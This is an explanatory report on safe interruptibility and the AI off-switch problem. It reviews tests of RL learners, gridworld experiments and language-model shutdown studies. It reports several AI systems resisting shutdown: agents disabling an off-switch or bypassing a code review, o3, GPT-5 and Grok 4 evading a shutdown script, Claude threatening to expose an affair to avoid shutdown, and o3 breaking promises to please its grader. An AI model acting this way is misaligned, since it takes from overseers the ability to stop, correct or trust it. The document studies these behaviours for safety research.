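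This is close to Armstrong's 2015 idea of compensating an agent for an interruption, and it requires an accurate estimate of how many points the robot loses from a well-prepared stop. If the compensation were 7 points, the robot would gain a point from each stop and have a reason to seek more of them. A network would have to estimate the right compensation for every situation where a stop might occur, and in this example an estimate more than half a point too low would make the robot hide.

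## Testing whether interruptions changed what the agent learned

A proof that interruptions don't affect an update rule applies to an agent only if the software meets the proof's assumptions. For example, Q-learning loses this guarantee if the software records proposed actions instead of executed ones, even though the formula is correct. A designer therefore has to test the agent as built. It makes sense to check single updates first, then compare whole training runs, and only then offer the trained agent a way to disable its off-switch, because a fault is much easier to trace in one update than in behaviour formed over millions of updates.

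### Comparing single updates

El Mhamdi and colleagues published no experiments, but their update condition can be tested almost directly. The evaluator saves a complete copy of the agent partway through training, including its Q-values, visit counts, replay buffer and any memory, then puts the copy in a chosen state, makes it execute a chosen action, lets it perform one update and records the new estimate. The evaluator repeats this many times with the response probability θ at 0 and equally many times with θ at 0.9. If the condition holds, the two sets of estimates should have the same distribution.

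The best state to test is one step before the state where operators interrupt the agent, because Sarsa's bias enters there. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the learning rate is 0.1, the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. In the next state, the best action has a Q-value of 3, standing still has a Q-value of 1, and the stop button is down. With θ at 0, Sarsa's new estimate is always 2.17. With θ at 0.9, it is 1.99 in nine repeats out of ten. A Q-learner's new estimate is always 2.17 for both values of θ. If the agent's targets span several steps, the evaluator has to start that many steps before the interruption.

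The evaluator should also test the same executed action twice, once when the agent chooses it and once when an override forces it. If an override makes a robot stand still and the software then changes the Q-value of moving, the software is recording the action the agent proposed instead of the one it executed.

Random rewards can hide a small bias. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the button is down on only 1% of visits to the next state, an evaluator would need about 60,000 repeats at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting Sarsa's bias. Holding the button down throughout reduces this to fewer than ten. In a simulator, the evaluator can also use the same random numbers at both settings, so that a neutral update rule gives identical results. The overrides then need their own random number generator, because an extra draw from a shared one would change every later reward.

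An agent can pass this test and still avoid interruptions. A learner that keeps a separate record of overrides passes if the evaluator compares only its Q-values, so the comparison has to include everything the policy depends on. In a group, the evaluator also has to interrupt one agent and inspect the updates of the others, since Bob's car learned to tailgate from interruptions to Adam's car. The test still cannot detect effects caused by where interruptions send the agents, such as two agents settling on one equilibrium instead of another. A learner that never updates also passes. Finally, a finite test cannot confirm that an agent will continue exploring forever.

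### Comparing paired training runs

To detect effects that build up over time, an evaluator can train several copies of the agent with interruptions and several without. The evaluator then turns off interruptions and exploration, puts every agent in the same states, and compares the actions they choose. The states should include the last points at which an agent can still avoid the place where operators interrupt it.

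Comparing total reward is not enough, because agents that avoid the operators by an equally good route earn just as much.

The groups can differ even if the agents learned nothing false, because interruptions can slow learning by keeping an agent away from part of its environment. Dynamic safe interruptibility allows this slowdown. Training both groups for longer helps to distinguish a delay from a bias, since a delay should shrink and a bias should remain. The comparison can also miss a bias if the agent cannot avoid the interruption. For example, an agent in a single corridor has to pass the operators whatever it has learned about them.

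### How counting time steps misled a cart-pole study

An amateur experiment from 2017 shows how easily the measure itself can create a difference. In *Outdated*, Möhn trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ) on the cart-pole task, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Sarsa(λ) is a version of Sarsa that updates several recent steps at once. In the interrupted version of the task, the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit right of centre.

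Möhn counted the time steps the cart spent on each side. With interruptions, Sarsa(λ) seemed to spend four to six times as many steps on the left as without them, and Q-learning two to three times as many. Möhn concluded that interruptions noticeably influenced both algorithms.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out a flaw, which Möhn explained in a forum comment under the name rmoehn. An uninterrupted cart can cross the line, come back and keep adding to the count, while an interrupted cart's episode ends as soon as it crosses. Suppose both carts behave identically, spending 100 steps on the left and 100 on the right before they cross. The interrupted cart has spent 50% of its counted steps on the right. If the uninterrupted cart comes back and spends another 100 steps on the right, its share is 67%. Interruptions therefore appear to have pushed the cart to the left, although they have not changed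 the policy.

The remedy was to stop counting at the first crossing in both versions. The pattern then became much less clear. Without interruptions, Sarsa(λ) spent 6.7 times as many steps on the left as on the right in one run, but 1.7 times as many on the right as on the left in another. Across five pairs of runs, the balance shifted to the left with interruptions in three pairs for Sarsa(λ) and four for Q-learning, and to the right in the rest. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much uninterrupted runs differ from each other before attributing any difference to interruptions.

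Möhn then repeated the study with ten times as much data. Each learner started from scratch at least 156 times and trained for 200 episodes each time. The table shows the cart's average position, where 0 is the centre and negative numbers mean the cart was to the left of it.

| Learner | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 |

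Both averages moved left, but Möhn didn't report how much they varied between runs and presented the results mostly as open questions. Möhn asked, for example, whether dropping the steps after a crossing is enough to make the comparison fair. It probably isn't, because the counts include the training period, and a learner whose episodes keep ending early has had less practice by its hundredth episode than an uninterrupted one. Testing the finished policies from identical starting positions would avoid this problem.

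The study also does not contradict the proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible, because the proof covers overrides that replace an action, while Möhn's interruptions ended the episode with a reward of 0, and his learners used an approximate formula instead of a table. Möhn suggested repeating the experiment with a proper interruption policy and a rising θ. Joel Lehman suggested letting a second learner decide when to interrupt the first, and rewarding the second for making the first behave badly. This test would suit the 2017 definition well, because the definition's update condition has to hold for every rule about when to interrupt.

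### The off-switch gridworld

Neither comparison directly tests whether an agent would interfere with its off-switch if it could, but an environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* does. The agent crosses a small warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile. When the agent steps on the tile, it has a 50% chance of being held there until the episode ends at 100 steps, still losing 1 point per step. A button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the path longer.

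*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes a short route of 8 steps and a route over the button of 12. An agent on the short route earns 42 if it is not stopped and loses 100 if it is, an average of −29. An agent that presses the button always earns 38. A reward-maximising agent can therefore gain 67 points on average by pressing the button to disable its switch.

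The environment also records a performance score that the agent never sees. The score equals the reward but counts only episodes without an interruption, so the short route scores 42 and the route over the button scores 38. An agent that ignores interruptions should take the short route.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* describes this score as an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility that can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Such an agent could press the button only in episodes where it would otherwise be interrupted. It would escape every interruption and still score an average of 40, 2 points below the maximum. The score could also introduce a bias if designers used it as a training objective. Because it leaves out interrupted episodes, it would favour actions whose bad outcomes tend to end in an interruption. Deleting those episodes from the training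 data has the same effect.

#### What A2C and Rainbow learned

The 2017 paper tested two then-recent neural-network learners, A2C (a policy-gradient method with a critic) and Rainbow (an extended form of Q-learning). The researchers trained both for a million steps on each of 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, but the interruptions did not affect what Rainbow learned, as the theory of Q-learning predicts.

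Rainbow's result depended partly on which action the software recorded during an interruption. The researchers had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded the executed action, "up", instead of the "left" it had proposed. Without this change, an interrupted episode could add more than 90 failed attempts to move left, while an uninterrupted one would add a single success. Rainbow would have learned that moving left off the tile works only about 1% of the time.

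They also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards of several steps before using a Q-value. With this feature on and set to three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid a different kind of interference with its actions in the whisky environment described below. Rainbow might therefore also have learned to press the button with that setting, but the paper does not report that test.

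### The cost of ignoring interventions

The whisky and gold environment tests whether an agent protects its ability to act. A gold coin worth 50 points lies at the goal, and a flask of whisky worth 5 points stands on the direct path. Once the agent drinks the whisky, 90% of its actions become random, so it takes far longer to reach the gold. The agent should therefore walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on this environment and on the off-switch gridworld. They call Safe Sarsa "Virtual Sarsa" and ordinary Sarsa "Empirical Sarsa". The table combines their results with those from *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

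| Algorithm | Disabled the off-switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Rainbow | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |
| A2C | Yes | Not tested |
| Rainbow with a Sarsa update | Not reported | No |

No algorithm behaved correctly in both environments. An operator's override and the whisky both make the executed action differ from the one the learner proposed. Q-learning values each state as if the best action will follow, so it values the whisky state as if the agent will walk straight to the gold. The direct path then looks better by the 5 points for the whisky plus the steps saved. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that actually follow, so its values account for the drunken stumbling, but also for the operators' overrides.

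An agent that leaves its off-switch alone for this reason has not learned to respect the switch. Langlois and Everitt note that one algorithm can behave correctly in both environments only if the designer treats the two changes differently, as with the damaged motor. The software would have to record the agent's proposed actions after the whisky and the executed actions after an operator's override.

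#### Details that affect the result

Langlois and Everitt made both environments easier to learn. They added a cell for interrupted agents next to the interruption tile in the off-switch gridworld, so that whether an agent is stopped depends only on its position. They also shrank the whisky grid. Random actions reduce the agent's reward less on a small grid, so they biased those actions away from the goal.

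The off-switch gridworld experiment also required changing the learning rate from one that falls with the number of visits to a fixed 0.1. With the falling rate, the loss caused by a permanent interruption spread back to earlier states extremely slowly. An evaluator who kept that rate and stopped early could have concluded that ordinary Sarsa ignores its off-switch.

The fixed rate caused a different problem. Near the end of training, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch, and some runs moved back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to unstable learning. Their appendix reports the same behaviour in the final policies of all runs, but an evaluator should still test an agent at several points in training, since one snapshot could catch it at an unusual moment. (The paper gives the length of training as 100 million steps in one place and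 10 million in another, and the number of runs as 15 and 10.)

The off-switch gridworld cannot distinguish Empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies, because both disable the switch. Another experiment does distinguish them. The agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the software tends to execute whichever action the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies learned to propose the worst action 65% of the time and the best only 2%, and earned 0.55. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will adjust its proposals to get around a supervisor also needs a test like this. The algorithms again differed in how far they adapted to oversight in a task where a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act.

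### What a button test can miss

An agent may leave the button alone because it never learned what the button does. In Riedl and Harrison's experiment, one agent would have earned more reward by disabling its button but did not discover this in 10,000 trials. The evaluator can check for this by starting some training episodes next to the button, or by giving the agent a reason unrelated to interruptions to press it and confirming that it can.

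The test also covers only one way of avoiding interruptions, which is to disable them with the button. An agent that never touches the button may still take a detour around the operators or hurry past them. The test would not reveal whether an agent seeks interruptions, but adding a second button that triggers them would help detect this.

A deployed agent should not be able to reach such a button at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends building stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. A button test measures whether the agent would disable its off switch if it had the chance, and a separate security test is needed to check whether it could do so in deployment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists.

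### Language-model agents in the off-switch gridworld

Two studies from 2026 gave the off-switch gridworld to language models as text. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models without training them on the task. The prompt showed the grid, told the model it was the letter A, and listed the four possible moves. It did not mention a goal, rewards or an off-switch. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

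| Model | Average reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao do not report how often each model pressed the button, and the scores are a poor substitute. An episode that never reaches the goal earns −50, so GPT-4.1-mini's average implies that it reached the goal only about 4% of the time. Its low score shows that it could not do the task, but gives little evidence of how it responds to interruptions.

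The best score, from Qwen3-235B-Thinking, is also misleading. The model reached the goal in about half of its episodes, the rate expected of an agent that takes the short route and never disables the interruption. But Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had misidentified the interruption tile, marked "I", as an item to collect. After being stopped there, it inferred that it had picked the item up, and it left the switch alone because it had not identified that there was one.

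Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a fuller description of the layout and how the environment works, still without mentioning safety. The models wrote out all their moves at the start of each episode. Gallego compared four conditions. Two kept the instructions fixed, and one of these also asked the model to reason step by step. In the other two, the model rewrote its own instructions after every three episodes, using either its rewards alone or its rewards and a warning for each button press. The table shows how many warnings the button triggered in the last three episodes, as the median of three runs with the range in brackets.

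| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 1 (1–2) | 0 (0–1) |
| Fixed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 2 (1–3) | 1 (0–1) |
| Rewrites instructions, sees rewards | 2 (1–2) | 0 (0–0) |
| Rewrites instructions, sees rewards and warnings | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) |

The figures for Claude understate how often it planned to press the button. According to Gallego, without warnings it always took the 12-step route that crosses the button. Judging by the rewards, an interruption seems to have frozen the agent before its first move and given it a reward of 0, so it could not carry out its plan in those episodes. If so, pressing the button could not prevent interruptions in this version, and the agents could not have learned from experience that pressing it increased their reward.

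With warnings, Claude stopped pressing the button after one round. Its rewritten instructions described the button's cell as a hazard and the interruption tile as safe, which Gallego counts as correct reasoning about the hazard. However, the test measured the same behaviour that triggered the warnings, and the rule covers only one cell on one map, not off-switches in general. A new map with a different button would be a better test. Gemini rarely pressed the button in any condition, so its zero presses after warnings are weak evidence that the warnings had an effect.

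Gallego also built a version in which the agent has to deploy code at a software company. A mandatory review halts the deployment half the time, but the agent can bypass it. With fixed instructions, both models bypassed the review in all five final episodes of every run. With warnings, neither model bypassed it. When given only rewards, Claude stopped bypassing the review, but Gemini bypassed it in all five episodes in the median run.

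The whisky environment gave different results in the two studies. In Gallego's version, which told the models about the 5-point bonus, both models took the whisky in every episode under fixed instructions, but learned to avoid it after one round of seeing their rewards. Çağatan and Zhao, whose prompt did not mention the bonus, judged that all four of their models nearly solved the task. But GPT-5-mini's average of 47.9 is higher than the 44 Gallego gives for the safe detour, which suggests that it sometimes drank the whisky and reached the gold anyway.

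### Separating behaviour in one episode from the effects of training

A Q-learner starts with a table that contains no information about the button, so any consistent preference it develops comes from training. A language model has already learned a great deal about buttons and switches before it sees the grid. Whether it presses the button can depend on the wording of the prompt, whether it reads the map correctly, and its reasoning during the episode.

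Neither 2026 study shows how interruptions during training affect what a language model learns. Gallego did not change the models' weights, so everything they learned was in the written instructions. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning on four of the gridworlds, but the off-switch gridworld was not one of them.

To measure the effect of interruptions, an evaluator would have to train one copy of a model on tasks with interruptions and another on the same tasks without them, then offer the button to both. Suppose the original model presses it in 50% of episodes, the copy trained without interruptions in 70%, and the copy trained with them in 90%. Training on the tasks would then have raised the rate by 20 percentage points, and the interruptions by another 20. Testing only the interrupted copy would not separate these two effects.

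The evaluator also needs enough test episodes to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 100 episodes per copy, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 90% is about 5 points, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With nine, the standard error is about 18 points, and the evaluator could not draw a conclusion. The evaluator should also train several copies of each kind, since Möhn's uninterrupted learners differed widely from one another.

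Gallego gives round-by-round results for two of Claude's runs in the off-switch gridworld. In the first round, before receiving any feedback, Claude pressed the button three times in the run with warnings and twice in the run that showed it only rewards. No earlier interruption in that environment could have taught it to do so, because it chose the route from the description alone. An update rule that ignores interruptions would not have prevented that choice, nor would it determine whether a language model obeys a request to shut down.

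## When the agent can reason about its off-switch

Dynamic safe interruptibility concerns only what an agent learns from each experience, so it does not determine how the agent responds to a shutdown it can foresee. Whether the agent accepts the shutdown depends on the goals it acquired in training and on how it treats the switch when it plans.

### Planning around a shutdown that has never happened

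Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step in an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, so its discounted return is 10 if it is never switched off. It learned the task with a neutral update rule, and nobody interrupted it during training, so the update condition holds trivially. The robot also has a model of the building that includes its off-switch. Under this model, there is a 20% chance that staff will soon switch the robot off for good, and disabling the switch would prevent this but reduce the robot's return by 1. If the robot plans with the whole model, its expected return is 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it. It therefore disables the switch, even though no interruption has affected its updates.

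A designer can instead make the robot plan as if the switch did nothing. Leaving the switch alone then appears to be worth the full 10, so the robot has no reason to disable it. This is how Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent avoids resisting the switch.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes how this could fail once such an agent understands people. The agent may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that kept moving after a press. It could then protect its reward by "playing dead". Playing dead also reduces its reward, so the agent might try to persuade the operators to leave it alone, or seek power over them.

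In their own design, the agent itself triggers the override. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is a large number. In an unfamiliar situation it cannot rule out a disaster, so the value it predicts falls. Once that value reaches −1, a trusted "mentor" takes over. The agent's beliefs depend on which actions were taken and what followed, regardless of who chose the actions, so these overrides don't bias its model of the environment, much as they don't bias Q-learning.

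Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these safety overrides is finite. With a large enough L, the agent never causes an event that has a simple description before a mentor has done so. But no computer could run the agent, and its own estimate triggers the override, so an operator who sees a danger that the agent has missed cannot use it. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard, and that a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop the successor.

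### Goals that interruptions did not teach

A neutral update rule keeps interruptions from distorting an agent's goals, but the rewards for ordinary steps can still teach it the wrong goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training had learned to pursue the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's answers. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues approval behaves just like one that does what its developers intend.

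The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
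|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, so beliefs about the grader came to matter much more. The experiment did not involve shutdown, but a model of this kind might stop on request as long as it believed the grader rewarded stopping. Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader, nothing ties its behaviour to what its developers intend. A neutral update rule would not correct this.

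Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue mathematically that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that the agent's learned goal is a reward function under which its behaviour in training is optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition, because the training rewards don't determine how much the agent values states it never visited. The paper calls these functions the *training-compatible goal set* and assumes that the agent's goal is drawn at random from it.

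For example, suppose an agent can shut down or move to one of three other states, where it can stay forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a state forever is worth ten times that state's reward, but the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once. Suppose the agent's goal gives one of these four outcomes a reward of 20 and the others 1. Shutting down is best only if it has the reward of 20, which is true in one of the four ways to assign the rewards. If the large reward were 5, shutting down would never be best. In general, if there are n states that a sufficiently patient agent can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

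The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. A robot that could return from an unfamiliar corridor to its usual work would violate the second assumption.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the random draw as unrealistic, because it implies that an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino one. Language models learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result is analytic, not experimental, and repeats a warning from Alexander Turner, who led the earlier work on power-seeking, that trained policies do not necessarily optimise reward.

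These objections undermine n/(n + 1) as a forecast for real agents, because nothing makes all the compatible goals equally likely. They don't refute the weaker claim that an agent that behaves well in training may behave differently later. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

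Interrupting an agent often during training would not necessarily narrow the range of goals compatible with that training. With a neutral update rule, the agent's values do not reflect what it loses by being stopped, so the interruptions also do not teach it whether being off is good or bad.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

*Utility indifference* removes the motive to resist by making up for what the agent would lose. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Soares and colleagues used Armstrong's idea of compensating rewards to make planning agents indifferent to a future change in their goals. For a shutdown, the payment is

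compensation = expected value of continuing − expected value of being off

For the robot above, this is 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0 + 10) = 10, while disabling it is still worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone.

The method works even if people press the button at random, because the agent doesn't have to interpret the press. But the method needs accurate estimates of both values, and the margin for error can be small, as in the earlier example of the robot and the crate.

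An indifferent robot also has no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch breaks and repairing it would cost 0.1, the robot gets 9.9 by repairing it and 10 by leaving it broken. If a shortcut saves 0.1 but cuts the switch's cable, the robot takes it. Soares and colleagues wanted more than indifference. According to Thorstad, their criteria for a *corrigible* agent include a tendency to repair broken safety measures and to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

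### Making the agent unsure what people want

The off-switch game gives a robot an incentive to keep its off-switch. The robot is considering an action but does not know how much the action is worth to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or tell the human what it plans to do and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve the game in general, but a small example shows how it works. Suppose the action is worth 4 with probability p and −6 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability q. Then

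value of acting at once = 4p − 6(1 − p)

value of waiting = 4p(1 − q) − 6(1 − p)q

| Robot's confidence that the action is good (p) | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |

Waiting is valuable because the human blocks bad actions. The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it will tolerate, and a robot that was certain would tolerate none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

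The human's decision also has to depend on whether the action is good. If the off-switch were triggered at random, waiting would only reduce the robot's chance of carrying out a good action.

Designers cannot simply make the robot extremely unsure, because it would then be bad at choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the number of available actions grows. They also assume that the robot can learn whether an action is good only from the human's decision. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

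*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the human first communicates a preference. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough. The paper leaves repeated interaction to future work.

The example suggests that, over repeated decisions, the robot could learn enough from the human to lose its reason to defer. Suppose p is 70% and the human errs 10% of the time, so the robot waits. If the human approves the action, the robot's confidence rises to about 95.5%. At that level it tolerates an error rate of only 6.7%, so it takes the same action without asking next time. This calculation considers one round at a time, and a robot that faced new kinds of action would remain uncertain for longer.

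### Removing the preference for a longer episode

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 how easily a preference about shutdown leads an agent to interfere with the shutdown button. In his theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Under six assumptions about its preferences and planning, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers the outcome without one, and causes the press if it prefers the outcome with one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it interfered.

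Thornley's remedy is to train agents to have no preference between episodes of different lengths. An agent may prefer collecting five coins to four in an episode of ten steps, but it should have no preference between a short episode and a long one. In the training method, called DReST, an episode earns less reward if the agent has often chosen the same length before, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, score such agents on two measures. *Usefulness* compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in an episode of that length. *Neutrality* measures how evenly it chooses between the lengths:

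Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

An agent can have an incentive to delay shutdown whether or not its update rule is neutral. Suppose it can collect at most one coin in a short episode and five in a long one, and that it can extend the episode by pressing a button that delays shutdown.

| Behaviour | Average coins | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always extends the episode | 5 | 1 | 0 |
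| Never extends it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Extends it half the time | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A perfectly neutral agent still delays its shutdown half the time when doing so doesn't reduce its reward, but it behaves differently when resisting does. Suppose an episode is equally likely to be short or long, and the agent earns 1 coin in a short one and 5 in a long one. Hiding from the staff raises the chance of a long episode to 90%, but the agent loses one coin by doing it. An ordinary agent hides, because its average rises from 3 coins to 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A neutral agent compares outcomes only within each length, and hiding would lose it one coin in both cases, so it doesn't hide.

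This approach does not require the human to make good decisions, as the off-switch game does, or anyone to calculate a compensation, as utility indifference does. It does assume that the lack of preference carries over from training to new situations. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues' agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures in gridworlds.

Thorstad objects that a longer episode is often better for everyone. If the long episode offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short one half the time and average 50.5 coins. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and argues that designers should find out how strongly agents resist shutdown before accepting it. The loss, which Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, matters most in long tasks where the agent decides when to finish.

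### Whether an agent should learn from being stopped

One objection to safe interruptibility, implied by the off-switch game, is that an agent that learns nothing from a stop throws away information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues go further and expect an agent to have a reason to preserve itself or to switch itself off if it does not treat a switch-off as evidence against its own estimate. Orseau and Armstrong can reply that if the reward function is correct, as they assume, there is no such information to lose.

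Suppose the warehouse robot is 95% sure that its owner wants it to carry boxes. It assumes that staff stop it 90% of the time when it is doing something unwanted and 10% of the time when it is not. One stop reduces its confidence to 68%, and a second reduces it to 19%. If the reward function is wrong, the robot has quickly learned something important, but if staff stopped it both times because of rain, it has drawn a false conclusion. A neutral learner would not be misled by the rain, but it would also miss any sign that its goal is wrong, because it ignores all stops.

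An agent that learns from stops therefore needs an accurate model of why people make them. It would have to recognise that rain leads to stops whatever the owner wants, and that some stops are made in bad faith, such as the malicious braking that El Mhamdi and colleagues give as a reason for ignoring interruptions. Even when Adam brakes honestly, the agent learns about Adam's preferences but little about Bob's.

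Orseau and Armstrong's reply also does not address what a stop can reveal about the environment, even when the reward function is correct and the stop gives no information about the goal. Someone who stops a robot at the top of the stairs knows that it would fall. A Q-learner with a correct penalty for falling discovers this only by ignoring a stop signal and falling. It could avoid the fall by learning from the stop, so the objection has some force even when the reward function is correct.

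A designer can get some of both benefits by having the agent learn its values with a neutral update rule while a separate log records each stop and the reason for it. People then use the log to correct the reward function or remove dangerous actions. Repeated stops for unwanted behaviour could therefore change the robot's goal, while stops for rain would not. This arrangement is an inference from the two positions. The update condition holds only between corrections, because after a correction the rewards depend on earlier stops.

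#### Requests as evidence

Thorstad argues that a request to shut down can change an agent's decision even if the agent would otherwise prefer to continue. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but it drops the food when told to. A request is also a warning, so it can raise the agent's estimate of the risk of continuing. Suppose shutting down is worth 0, and continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to a disaster. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, continuing is worth 8.99 on average, so it is the better choice. If an urgent request raises the agent's estimate to 2%, continuing is worth −10.2 and the agent should stop.

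This response to Thornley's theorem works only if the agent cares about the disaster and trusts the person who warns it. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects agents to lack such concern has to justify that expectation. The late version of o3 that broke its promises in order to satisfy the grader is modest evidence for it, although a broken promise in a coding task is far from a disaster.

Thorstad concludes that the usual arguments do not yet show that shutdowns that would prevent an existential catastrophe would be difficult. Most shutdowns are much more ordinary. When an operator halts a coding agent to free up a server, continuing poses no risk of disaster, so the agent has much less reason to infer that it should stop.

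### What happens when people ask language models to stop

In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad describes, thirteen language models worked through a series of math problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

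An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Google DeepMind researchers then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when they were told how to carry out the shutdown, or that a more capable system would replace them. Much of the original resistance therefore seems to have come from a conflict between finishing the task and an unclear announcement, rather than from a fixed aim of staying on.

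Ambiguity cannot explain every result. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. But a model might recognise an invented scenario like this as a test.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) address both problems by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of ordinary work. They tested seven models on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with software developers. Outside judges found the real sessions harder to recognise as tests. The researchers varied the reason given for the request, such as an emergency or a cancelled task, and inserted requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.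 The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the system to check the request's digital signature.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which the model should have kept working after reading a false shutdown request in a file or query result.

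| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Obeyed a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When models could not check who sent a request, those that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to obey false ones, so a low rate of non-compliance does not by itself show that a model responds well to being stopped. Adding a signature check improved the results, but the signature may not be the only cause, because that version also named a trusted operator and listed the ways to respond.

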